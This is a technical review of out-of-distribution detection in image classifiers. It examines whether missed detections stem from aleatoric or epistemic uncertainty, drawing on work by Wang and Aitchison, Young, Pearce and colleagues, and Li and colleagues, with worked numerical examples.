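Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, give a different reason for using the aleatoric estimate. They start with how people build datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Several annotators label each picture, and it enters the dataset only if they agree. If a picture shows a radio and the only labels are "cat" and "dog", annotators who must answer can only choose at random, so they will probably disagree, which keeps the picture out.

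If *S* annotators choose independently and each picks class *y* with probability *p*_y, the probability that they fail to agree is

1 − Σ *p*_y^*S*.

Wang and Aitchison treat this as the probability that the picture has no well-defined label. With two classes and ten annotators, the formula gives the following values:

| Class probabilities | Probability of an undefined label |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.998 |
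| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.65 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) | 0 |

The value is highest for an even split, so an uncertain prediction is a sign that the input belongs to no class. When a digit classifier is given an image of a jacket, Mukhoti and colleagues regard the true label probabilities as undefined, whereas Wang and Aitchison define them by the digits annotators would choose if forced to pick one. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the sense that these choices would remain unpredictable even if we knew the probabilities.

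However, the argument is about the annotators' probabilities, and a detector has only the network's. Annotators can see that a radio is neither a cat nor a dog. A network trained only on pictures that passed the selection never had to learn this, and it may give the radio a probability of 0.99 for "cat". The formula would then give a probability of only 0.10 that the label is undefined.

Wang and Aitchison's own toy experiment shows this problem. They trained a small network on two half-moon classes with 2,000 points each and calculated the probability of an undefined label across the plane. This probability was high only in a narrow region around the boundary between the classes. Almost everywhere else, including far from any training point, the network predicted a label with certainty.

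They therefore add examples that have no proper label to the training data and train the network to give them a high probability of being undefined. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, their method reached an AUROC of 97.3% on house numbers, compared with 90.4% for a Bayesian network trained without such examples. The other test inputs were textures, artificial shapes and random noise. None of these closely resembles a known class, so the results do not show whether the method would catch a dog that looks like a cat to the network.

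### The cost of using entropy

Ambiguous inputs from known classes also have high entropy, and Wang and Aitchison's formula gives them a high probability of being undefined. This is reasonable for keeping every doubtful picture out of a collection, but it is a drawback for finding new classes, because some of the rejected inputs will belong to known ones.

Pearce and colleagues point out that a good classifier should be uncertain where known classes overlap. A detector that has to accept 95% of known inputs must then accept many uncertain predictions, so it can reject fewer unknown inputs. With trucks and cats centred at −2 and 2 on the fur feature, a detector based on softmax confidence catches 33% of the pushchairs while accepting 95% of known inputs. If we move the known classes to −1 and 1, the best classifier mislabels 16% of known inputs instead of 2%, and the detector catches only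 8% of the same pushchairs. The AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.64.

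## Which kinds of overlap are aleatoric

Whether an overlap is aleatoric depends on what we are uncertain about. A classifier predicts which known class an input belongs to, while a detector predicts whether it belongs to any known class. We can be certain which known class fits a photograph best and still be completely uncertain whether it belongs to any of them.

### Three overlaps and two questions

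In class overlap, the uncertainty is about which label applies, as with a handwritten shape halfway between a 1 and a 7. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, give the example of a photograph of a cat next to a dog. If a network has been trained on both classes, softmax makes it divide the probability between them, even if it identifies both animals perfectly. The uncertainty in both examples is aleatoric in the ordinary sense, but it does not involve unknown classes.

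In one example of input overlap, a classifier has been trained to recognise one species of mushroom, and a second species, absent from its training labels, looks identical in photographs. The two differ only in spore colour, which the photographs do not show. Someone who had studied thousands of labelled photographs of both species could say how often such a photograph shows each one, but not which species a particular photograph shows. The uncertainty about whether the species is known or unknown is therefore aleatoric. Adding the second species to the list of classes would turn the input overlap into a class overlap without changing the photographs, and it would be odd to say that this changed the nature of the uncertainty.

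The same photograph leaves no uncertainty about which known class to assign, because every such picture in the training data is labeled as the known species. The true probability of that label is therefore 1, so a good classifier will be confident and its aleatoric estimate will be low.

In feature overlap, a network gives different inputs the same features, as with the sharp photographs of a dog and a cat. Someone who sees only the features cannot tell the two apart, however many examples they study. If we take the features as given, the uncertainty about whether an input is known or unknown is therefore aleatoric here too. But the photographs themselves contain the information needed to tell them apart, and another network could use it, so feature overlap is aleatoric only if nobody can change the features.

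We can write the difference as a formula. Let *U* indicate whether the input comes from an unknown class, let *x* be the input and *z* its features, and let *H*(*U* | *x*) be the average entropy of *U* that remains once we know *x*. Since the network computes *z* from *x*, the features cannot contain more information about *U* than the input does, so

*H*(*U* | *z*) = *H*(*U* | *x*) + *I*(*U*; *x* | *z*),

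where the last term is the information about *U* that the input contains and the features have lost. Suppose that cats are known, dogs are unknown and both are equally common. One in ten pictures of each shows only a curled-up back that could belong to either animal, the other pictures are clear, and the network gives all of them the same features. Then *H*(*U* | *z*) is 1 bit, of which 0.1 bits come from input overlap and 0.9 bits from the features. A detector that sees only the features faces the full bit and cannot tell the two parts apart.

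These amounts also depend on how common unknown inputs are, which can't be determined from the training data. If only one animal in a hundred is a dog, the entropy for a picture of a curled-up back falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. The overlap does not change, because the picture is still equally typical of both animals.

### Would labelled examples help?

Overlap between an unknown class and a known one is aleatoric if even the best possible classifier could not tell them apart using the available inputs. If a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unknown class could tell them apart, the inputs contain the difference, and the original classifier's uncertainty was epistemic because it had not been trained on such examples.

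We can train a new last layer on the existing features to find out whether they still contain the difference between unknown inputs and known classes. To find out whether the inputs themselves contain it, we retrain all layers.

| Unknown class | New last layer on the old features | Whole network retrained | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs whose snout length is still in the features | Succeeds | Succeeds | No overlap; the old class scores ignored an available difference |
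| Dogs whose snout length an earlier layer has removed | Fails | Succeeds | Feature overlap |
| Mushrooms that differ only in their spores | Fails | Fails | Input overlap |

The first row covers the long-snouted dogs of the two-feature example, where the failure came from the score and not from an overlap.

The test is more convincing when the classifier succeeds than when it fails. A classifier may fail because it had too few examples or too little training, so a failure does not prove that the inputs overlap. Success on new pictures proves that the two collections differ, but the difference may not be in the objects. If all the cat pictures came from one camera and all the dog pictures from another, the classifier could learn to recognise the cameras.

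### Why the answer depends on the model and the measurements

The test assumes a fixed kind of input and classifier, and changing either can change the answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a learning problem by its inputs, its possible outcomes, the set of rules the learner can choose from, and the probability distribution that produces the data. They treat "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as meaningful only relative to these four. They quote the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who wrote in 2009 that an uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another.

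Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate when a second is added. The second measurement removes aleatoric uncertainty but adds epistemic uncertainty, because a rule with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The same happens with the mushrooms if we start recording spore colour. The two species are now distinguishable in principle, but we do not yet know which colour belongs to which. This uncertainty is epistemic, and labelled examples can remove it.

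Conversely, removing detail from the input can turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. If we shrink sharp photographs of cats and dogs to a few pixels, the difference between them may disappear, and no number of labelled examples at that size will bring it back. A network's layers do something similar when they remove the snout, but the original photograph is still available, so we can train another network on it.

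This explains why one person can reasonably call feature overlap aleatoric while another calls it epistemic. An engineer who buys a trained network and builds a detector on its last-layer features can't recover information missing from those features, so the uncertainty is irreducible for that engineer. It is reducible for the team that trained the network, because they can change the features. A claim that a missed detection had "aleatoric causes" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was held fixed.

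A new class changes the second item on Hüllermeier and Waegeman's list, the possible outcomes. They compare this to a coin-tossing experiment in which a third result, "invalid", becomes possible. One can estimate from past tosses how uncertain the coin's bias is, but not the probability of an outcome nobody had allowed for. They also distinguish uncertainty about which rule in the learner's set is best from uncertainty about whether the set contains the right rule, and they count both as epistemic. A classifier limited to cats, trucks and airplanes has no right rule for a dog, because every rule in its set divides all the probability among those three classes. More training data help the learner find the best rule in the set, but they do not add a missing one.

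Malinin and Gales treat distributional uncertainty as a separate category, while Fakour and colleagues count it as part of data uncertainty. This disagreement is another reason to state the question and the fixed conditions instead of relying on the label alone.

### Label probabilities outside the training distribution

A more basic objection is that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined for many unknown inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note that the true label probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*) exist only where the input distribution has support, meaning where inputs can occur. Mukhoti and colleagues relied on the same point when they ignored the entropy for an image of a jacket, and it also applies to a clear photograph of a dog if the training distribution contains only cats, trucks and airplanes.

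The objection does not apply to class overlap, because ambiguous known inputs occur in the training distribution. With input overlap, pictures like the unknown mushroom also occur there, but always with the known label, so their label probabilities are defined and leave no uncertainty about the label. The question "known or unknown?" is aleatoric only under a wider distribution that includes both species, such as all the mushrooms that users will photograph.

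Whether feature overlap is aleatoric depends on whether we condition on the picture or on its features. The picture of the dog has no *p*(*y* | *x*), but its features do have a *p*(*y* | *z*) because cats share them, and this distribution gives "cat" a probability close to 1. So we should not expect high aleatoric uncertainty about the label even if we treat the features as fixed. It is still uncertain whether the input belongs to a known class, and the entropy of the class probabilities does not measure that.

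The objection also relies on a clear boundary between inputs that can occur and inputs that cannot. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, explain why this boundary is hard to draw. If real photographs occupy only a thin region of the space of all pixel values, a little noise is enough to push a picture of a cat out of that region, though we would still want to label it a cat. In practice, people assume that label probabilities change little between very similar pictures. This assumption works for the noisy cat but does not determine how far the label "cat" extends towards dogs.

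#### Epistemic uncertainty can be low there too

Even if aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for the dog, epistemic uncertainty does not necessarily take its place, as D'Angelo and Henning show with a thought experiment. Suppose a learner considers only two rules, which give different answers for every input. After enough training data, the learner knows which rule is correct and has no epistemic uncertainty left, even about inputs unlike any it has seen. Whether uncertainty stays high on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on which rules the learner considered.

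They compare two sets of rules whose uncertainty they can calculate exactly. One is a Gaussian process, which predicts an average and a variance for every input. It uses an RBF kernel, which makes predictions similar for nearby inputs. The variance starts at the same value everywhere and falls only near training data. With a single training point, a kernel width of 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at that point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. High variance therefore lets a detector identify inputs that are far from the training data.

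The other is an infinitely wide neural network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its uncertainty varies with the input even before training. Henning and colleagues used two clusters of training points centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). For a network with one hidden layer and all prior variances set to 1, the formula gives a starting variance of 3.5 at the centre of each cluster but only 1.5 halfway between them, so the empty region starts with less uncertainty than the regions where the data will appear. In a related test with two rings of points, only the RBF kernel gave uncertainties that made it possible to detect inputs at the centre or between the rings.

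D'Angelo and Henning found similar patterns in networks of ordinary width, so infinite width does not explain the result. However, most of these experiments used two-dimensional inputs and a regression task. They also trained the infinitely wide network on 1,000 images of two digits and found one unfamiliar image of clothing with much lower uncertainty than one test image of a known digit. They picked the most extreme image of each kind, so the comparison shows that this can happen but not how often.

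Low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can be correct. In another experiment, D'Angelo and Henning used data that follow a repeating pattern. A Gaussian process with a built-in assumption of repetition had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for one without it, and was also confident far from the training data. That confidence is correct if the pattern continues there. A classifier that confidently labels a dog as a cat also extends a rule beyond its training data, but the rule is wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the cats and trucks in the training set.

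### Young's proof that more of the same data may not help

Many texts define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data can remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition can contradict the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The proof uses an example with only two possible inputs, which we can think of as two locations, 0 and 1. Nature tosses a fair coin once and keeps the result, the hidden bit *J*, secret. At location 0, every label is a fresh toss of another fair coin and has nothing to do with *J*. At location 1, the label is always equal to *J*. All training data come from location 0, and the task is to predict a label at location 1. The argument has five steps:

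1. The training labels are random in the same way whether *J* is 0 or 1, so they carry no information about *J*, however many there are.
2. The label to be predicted equals *J*, so its entropy stays at log 2, which is 1 bit or about 0.69 in natural units.
3. Somebody who knew *J* would know the label for certain, so the aleatoric part is zero.
4. The whole log 2 is therefore mutual information between *J* and the label, which is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.
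5. A single labelled example from location 1 reveals *J* and removes all of the uncertainty.

All of the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, but more training data would not reduce it, so none of it is epistemic by the definition. If every uncertainty must be either aleatoric or epistemic, the uncertainty is aleatoric by the definition, but step 3 shows that the aleatoric part is zero. The measure and the definition are therefore incompatible.

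Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of collecting data. He divides it into three parts:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** remains even when *J* is known.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears with more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** disappears only with data from a different source.

Suppose now that the labels at location 1 are noisy, and each equals *J* with a probability of only 0.9. The total uncertainty of 0.69 nats then consists of 0.33 aleatoric and 0.37 epistemic. A million more examples from location 0 would leave both parts unchanged, but ten examples from location 1 would reduce the epistemic part to at most 0.006 nats, according to Young's upper bound.

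#### Additional data can change the kind of uncertainty

More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty by turning aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, as the spore colour did. Suppose that *J* and the label are two independent coin tosses, and that a sensor shows whether they match. Without the sensor, knowing *J* would not help to predict the label, so all of the uncertainty about the label is aleatoric. With the sensor's reading, knowing *J* would reveal the label, so all of it is epistemic. The total is 1 bit in both cases.

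Young proves that if ordinary training data carry no information about *J*, they can never reduce the epistemic part and may increase it. In an experiment with Gaussian processes, the epistemic part rose from 0.0115 with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. The increase was small in absolute terms but occurred in every comparison. A common way to check a method is to see whether its epistemic estimate falls as training data are added, but in a case like this a correct estimate would not fall.

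#### Applying the proof to unknown classes

Young does not discuss unknown classes, so any application to them is an inference. Location 0 would correspond to photographs of cats, trucks and airplanes, and location 1 to photographs of dogs. The hidden bit would be whether furry animals with long snouts belong to a known class. A classifier learns labels for the pictures it gets, so a million more labelled cats would not tell it which label a dog should have, but labelled dogs would. On this reading, uncertainty about a clearly visible unknown object is mechanism-reducible, and one way to identify such uncertainty is to ask whether labelled examples of the unknown class would reduce it.

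The analogy has an important gap because the locations of the training data in Young's example carry no information about *J*, while with real classes the absence of certain pictures is informative. If 1% of all cats had long snouts, the probability of finding none among 1,000 randomly chosen cats would be about 0.00004. If the training set is a fair sample of cats and includes no long-snouted ones, that is therefore good evidence that long-snouted animals are not cats. An ordinary classifier ignores this evidence because it learns only which label goes with a given input, but a density estimate uses it as long as the features still represent snout length. The proof therefore applies better to the class probabilities than to everything one could learn from the training pictures.

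When inputs overlap, the uncertainty about whether an individual photograph shows a known or an unknown mushroom species is aleatoric as long as we have only photographs. Labelled photographs of the second species do not remove it, even though they come from a new source. Recording the spore colour would help, but that means measuring something new, not just collecting examples from a new source.

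### What the proof implies for ensembles

Young also examines ensemble disagreement in two settings. The first is a network that trains on many small tasks, each with its own hidden bit, and learns to predict well from each task's data. In the noisy example, *J* cannot be inferred from the data, so the best prediction gives each label a probability of one half. With enough training, all ensemble members make this prediction, so their disagreement disappears. The true epistemic uncertainty is still 0.37. For the disagreement to match it, half of the members would have to predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

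Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, using the networks' disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Between 10 and 30,000 training steps, the predictions improved, but the estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, further below the true value, which stayed at 0.368.

The second setting is a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and training leaves each member close to its random starting point in all directions that the data do not determine. If the starting weights have standard deviation *α*, the variance of the members' predictions for an input *x* is

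*α*² ‖*P* *x*‖²,

where *P* *x* is the part of *x* that lies in the directions absent from the training data. If the true weights come from a distribution with standard deviation *τ*, the correct variance has the same form with *τ* in place of *α*. The ensemble's estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of (*α*/*τ*)². If *α* is a tenth of *τ*, the ensemble reports a hundredth of the true variance. If *α* is ten times *τ*, it reports a hundred times too much. In experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, the measured variances agreed with the formula to within a median error of 1.9%.

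This formula is still useful because *P* *x* is larger for inputs with more content in unfamiliar directions. An ensemble might then rank inputs sensibly even if the scale is wrong, and the AUROC depends only on the ranking. But if the features have already lost the direction in which dogs differ from cats, the ranking fails because *P* *x* is no larger for dogs than for cats, whatever the starting weights.

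Neither setting is an image classifier trained once on a fixed list of classes. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two, but the theorems do not prove this. The first setting is also less of a problem for a detector than the dog is, because total entropy is high when ensemble members agree on an even split but not when they agree on "cat".

### Likely replies to Young

Most researchers would probably reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but argues that it concedes his point, because one must now specify which data. He adds that people often act on the stricter definition, whatever they say they believe. For example, some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. This is a fair criticism of those systems, but it is weaker against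 anyone who defines epistemic uncertainty as not knowing which label rule is correct. Under that definition, which does not refer to data, the hidden bit is epistemic without contradiction.

Another possible reply is that the example is artificial because its training data never come from location 1, whereas a real collection might include a few dogs. Young therefore considers training data with a small share from location 1. The epistemic part then eventually falls to zero, but if the share is small, it falls so slowly that these pictures help little when data are limited. In the noisy example with one picture in 100,000 from location 1, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 78,000 training pictures, by his bound.

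Another objection is that Young's result depends on including the hidden bit *J* in the model, with a learner who considers both of its values possible. If a classifier's set of rules excludes the possibility that a furry animal belongs to no known class, its calculated epistemic uncertainty may be close to zero even though the relevant knowledge is missing. D'Angelo and Henning's thought experiment with two rules has the same structure. This does not make Young's proof wrong, but it means that one cannot determine the true epistemic uncertainty about an unknown class from a trained network alone.

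Young credits earlier work with observing that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility are separate matters. He presents the formal proof and the results on ensembles as his contribution.

### Ambiguous pictures and faulty labels in test collections

So far, we have assumed that the test labels are correct. But a detector can appear to miss an unknown input because the picture shows a known class, or because the known and unknown classes have no clear boundary. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined pictures from the OpenOOD benchmarks that were labelled unknown but that their detector accepted as known. They attributed many of these errors to overlap between known and unknown inputs, to classes that differ only in fine details, or to unknown objects that take up a small part of a scene typical of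 ImageNet.

This is an impression from selected pictures, without counts, and it comes from the team whose detector made the errors. It fits where the errors occur. With ImageNet as the known data and a Swin-T network, the detector's AUROC was 70% and 86% on the two near-OOD collections, but between 94% and 97% on three far-OOD ones. However, we would see the same pattern if the pictures were clear and only the features overlapped, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the errors come from the test pictures themselves.

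Three problems with test pictures are easy to confuse, although they require different corrections:

| Test picture labelled "unknown" | Would a careful second look settle the matter? | Would a better picture? | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It clearly shows an object from a known class | Yes | Not necessary | The label of this picture |
| It shows a ship that fits both the known class "ocean liner" and the unknown class "cruise liner" | No | Probably not | The definitions of the classes |
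| It is too blurred to tell a known object from an unknown one | No | Yes | Nothing in the label; the input lacks information |

Only the blurred picture is ambiguous because it lacks information. In the first row, the picture contains enough information, but the annotation is wrong. If a detector accepts a clearly visible truck from a collection of supposedly unknown objects, the benchmark counts that correct decision as an error.

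The overlap between the two kinds of ship is harder to categorise. If annotators use both names for the same ships, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both will fail to separate them, just as it would with the mushrooms, so by that test the classes have input overlap. But there is no hidden fact that a better camera could reveal, because the list of classes does not specify where one ends and the other begins. The uncertainty about which name the benchmark uses is aleatoric, but merging the two classes would remove it, and it provides little evidence about a detector's ability to recognise new kinds of object.

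Even a moderate number of known objects in an unknown collection can distort the results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures labeled unknown show known classes and look like ordinary examples of them. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of known inputs will accept about 95 of these pictures, so its measured FPR@95 is 9.5% instead of zero. Its AUROC is 0.95 instead of 1, because it can rank the 100 pictures no better than chance against the known ones. If a weaker detector accepts 30% of the truly unknown pictures, its measured FPR@95 rises to 36.5%, and about a quarter of the acceptances counted as errors are correct.

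*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* used disagreement between annotators to check aleatoric estimates on CIFAR-10. This disagreement can also help to distinguish careless labels from ambiguous pictures. Suppose 50 people label each picture. If 48 choose "cat" and the other two choose "truck" and "ship", those two were probably careless. If 27 choose "cat" and 23 choose "dog", the picture is probably unclear. These cases couldn't be told apart with only one label per picture.

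Annotators' votes on the known classes of CIFAR-10 measure only class overlap. To measure input overlap, annotators would have to label a mix of pictures from known and unknown classes, choosing from the names of all the classes. A picture that confuses them would be a good candidate for input overlap but not proof of it, because people might miss details that a network could use.

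## Measuring how much each cause contributes to missed detections

A detector can miss an unknown input because the network gives it the features of a known class, because the score doesn't use a difference that the features still contain, or because the detector has to allow more uncertainty to accommodate ambiguous known inputs. Researchers have tried to measure how much each cause contributes by changing the score or retraining part of the system and recording how much detection improves.

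### Comparing three scores on the same network

Pearce and colleagues made an early attempt in 2021. They trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on one of five collections and took the unknown inputs from the other four. They repeated this for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). On each network they compared three scores:

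1. The entropy of the class probabilities.
2. The same entropy after multiplying the features by 0.1. This corrects for saturation, where the largest probability rounds to exactly 1 for many inputs and the detector cannot rank them. If the scores of two classes differ by 20 for one input and by 30 for another, a computer will typically round both probabilities to 1. After the rescaling, the differences are 2 and 3, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95.
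3. The density of the features, estimated with as many bell-shaped clouds as there are classes.

Pearce and colleagues use differences in AUROC to divide the shortfall from a perfect 100% among the causes. They attribute any gain from the rescaling to saturation, and the further gain from using the density to two causes together. One is softmax extrapolation, where unknown inputs lie beyond the known classes and get even higher confidence than known inputs. The other is conflation with aleatoric uncertainty, where ambiguous known inputs get the low confidence that unknown inputs should get. They attribute the shortfall that remains with the density score to feature overlap, since no score can separate inputs that have the same features.

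The rescaling made no difference to these networks, so the table leaves it out. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Known collection | Accuracy | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of density | Extrapolation and aleatoric conflation | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 96.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
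| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The original table appears to have two errors. It lists 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, but 100 − 89.3 is 10.7, and only 10.7 gives the listed average of 7.4. The caption also describes saturation as the dominant cause of failure, although its average contribution is zero. In the text, Pearce and colleagues conclude that feature overlap contributes more than extrapolation. This is true on average, but on Fashion-MNIST extrapolation contributes 9.7 points and feature overlap 1.5.

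#### The aleatoric share

Pearce and colleagues attribute to aleatoric uncertainty and extrapolation together 4.2 of the 11.6 points that softmax entropy loses. They combine the two because both shrink the region in which softmax confidence can catch an unknown input, and they never measure them separately. The aleatoric share could therefore be anything from zero to 4.2 points.

They also chose datasets they consider to have little ambiguity, and they suggest using high accuracy to identify such datasets. CIFAR-100 doesn't meet that criterion, since its accuracy is 72%, yet it has the smallest combined figure for extrapolation and aleatoric conflation. This is weak evidence against a large aleatoric share, because accuracy can also be low when there are too few training images per class.

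Dirty-MNIST, in which half the images are ambiguous blends of digits, gives a rough idea of what happens when ambiguity is common. Softmax entropy separated its images from pictures of clothes with an AUROC of about 84%, compared with around 94% when Pearce and colleagues used only ordinary digits. The networks and training also differed, so we can't attribute all ten points to ambiguity, but its contribution may well be larger than any in the table. Most real datasets contain a far smaller share of ambiguous images.

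The unknown inputs were also mostly unlike the known ones. Pearce and colleagues describe them as coming from arbitrary, unrelated collections, although CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar in style. In two of the 20 pairings, however, the "unknown" inputs belong to known classes, because MNIST and SVHN both show the digits 0 to 9. If a network trained on SVHN's house numbers accepts a handwritten 7 from MNIST as a 7, it is correct, but the test counts this as a miss. Some of the 6.8 points of "feature overlap" for SVHN may come from such cases.

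#### Why the overlap figure is probably too high

The subtraction attributes every failure of the density score to overlapping features, but even a perfect density estimate is not always the best detector. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, the known inputs are normally distributed around 0 and the unknown ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the known inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it gives values below 0 the same score as values equally far above 0. A detector that rejects only high values reaches 0.921, the best possible result. The subtraction would attribute 14.5 points to overlap, but only 7.9 of them are unavoidable with this feature.

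Li and colleagues found the same problem in a real network. They fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did this, the Gaussians fit the known images less and less well, but detection of unknown images steadily improved.

Pearce and colleagues reduced the problem by tuning their density estimate to detect the unknown inputs as well as possible. Some of the problem must remain, so the 7.4 points are best read as an upper estimate of how much feature overlap contributes. A better detector using the same features would lower that figure and might reverse the conclusion that overlap matters more than the choice of score.

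#### The pre-trained networks

In a second experiment, Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet-B1 on one of five image collections, which showed satellite views, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The other four collections again supplied the unknown inputs. The density score had an AUROC of at least 99.9% in every case, so feature overlap could account for almost none of the missed detections.

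The experiment changed several things besides pre-training, so we can't tell from it whether pre-training removed the overlap. The network was different, the pictures were larger, and telling a satellite picture from a cat is much easier than telling a CIFAR-10 picture from a CIFAR-100 one. Even plain softmax entropy reached between 98.2% and 100%. A fair comparison would use the same network and the same five collections with and without pre-training.

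### Training a classifier on the unknown pictures

A classifier's failure to find the unknown class in the features, even after training on examples of it, is better evidence of feature overlap than a density score's failure. Li and colleagues used this idea in 2025, starting with the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which correctly classified 95% of the test pictures of those classes. When they used the Mahalanobis distance of the features to detect dogs, the AUROC was only 0.537. In a plot of the two directions in which the features vary most, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

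This strongly suggests feature overlap but does not prove it. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the plot leaves out 510 directions, and a distance score may give too little weight to the direction that matters. In a similar test, Li and colleagues trained a small network on automobiles and trucks. It classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. The examples they show are clearly dogs, so faulty labels do not explain the confidence.

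For larger networks, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate known from unknown pictures by their features. They tested it on new pictures from the same collections, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unknown inputs: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist. The oracle learns from labelled unknown pictures, which a normal detector doesn't have, so its result is meant to show how much any detector could achieve with these features.

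#### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues used the oracle to divide the Mahalanobis method's errors by cause. They attribute the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score to indistinguishable features. They then found the main directions of variation in the known and unknown features combined, and applied the Mahalanobis method again using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. They attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant features, which are directions that added noise to the distance without helping to separate known from unknown pictures.

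Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis method has an AUROC of 70%, the version with selected directions 82%, and the oracle 90%. Of the 30 points the ordinary method falls short of 100%, 12 come from irrelevant features and 10 from indistinguishable ones. The remaining 8 come from errors that the oracle avoids for some other reason.

Selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. In the two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. This method therefore missed many unknown pictures even though their features differed from those of known pictures, and neither ambiguity nor feature overlap explains these misses.

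However, there is no way to know in advance which directions a detector should select. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist pictures. Li and colleagues also tested two established methods that use only known pictures to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions. On ImageNet-OOD, these methods barely improved detection with the transformers and sometimes made it worse. These results agree with the theorem that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the unknown inputs.

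#### Whether the remaining error is irreducible

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible and write that no feature-based method can detect the pictures that cause it. The claim is true of linear detectors on a fixed set of features, but it is overstated in two respects.

Other detectors may use the same features better than a linear one. In the two-feature example, the fleece-covered pushchairs lie halfway between trucks and cats on the fur feature. A linear classifier can only split inputs into those with more fur than some value and those with less, so its AUROC is 0.5. The method would therefore count the pushchairs as indistinguishable, although softmax confidence detects them with an AUROC of 0.86. Real networks have hundreds of features, which give a linear classifier more ways to separate the pictures, but it may still miss differences that a more flexible classifier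 would find.

The error also comes from the features, not the photographs. Li and colleagues make the same point when they say that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from trucks and cars. Their comparison of twelve networks confirms it, because the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD shrank, though very slowly, with larger networks and more training data. Such an error is epistemic if the features can change.

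The largest network, a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2 on pictures from across the internet, still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. An error of 5%, or an AUROC of 95%, would result, for example, if 10% of the unknown pictures had exactly the same features as typical known ones and the oracle separated all the others perfectly. The oracle would rank those 10% no better than chance, which would lower the AUROC by five points.

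Input overlap can account for no more than this residual error, because the oracle separates all the other pictures using information in the photographs. Some of the residual error may instead come from the network or the linear classifier. However, the oracle could be using differences in how people collected the pictures. This is less of a worry for ImageNet-OOD, which comes from the same larger collection as ImageNet, than for textures or iNaturalist.

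The training data of large networks may also include the classes that are meant to be unknown. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. But networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which is the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD with almost no change in accuracy. These networks were trained on the "unknown" classes, so their AUROC doesn't measure how well they would detect new ones.

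#### Known pictures with several valid labels

The most direct evidence for an aleatoric contribution comes from ImageNet photographs that show more than one known class. Li and colleagues identified these using human annotations that list every label that fits each picture. The networks were much more uncertain about these pictures than about other pictures of known classes. Uncertainty scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

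The overall AUROC is a weighted average over the known pictures, so the effect of ambiguous pictures depends on how common they are. Suppose a quarter of the known pictures have several valid labels and an AUROC of 0.6 against the unknown ones, while the rest have 0.8. The overall AUROC is then 0.75, which is 0.05 lower than it would be without the ambiguous pictures. If only 5% of the known pictures were ambiguous, the drop would be 0.01.

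These pictures mainly cause false alarms. They lead to missed detections only indirectly, by forcing the detector to accept more uncertain inputs.

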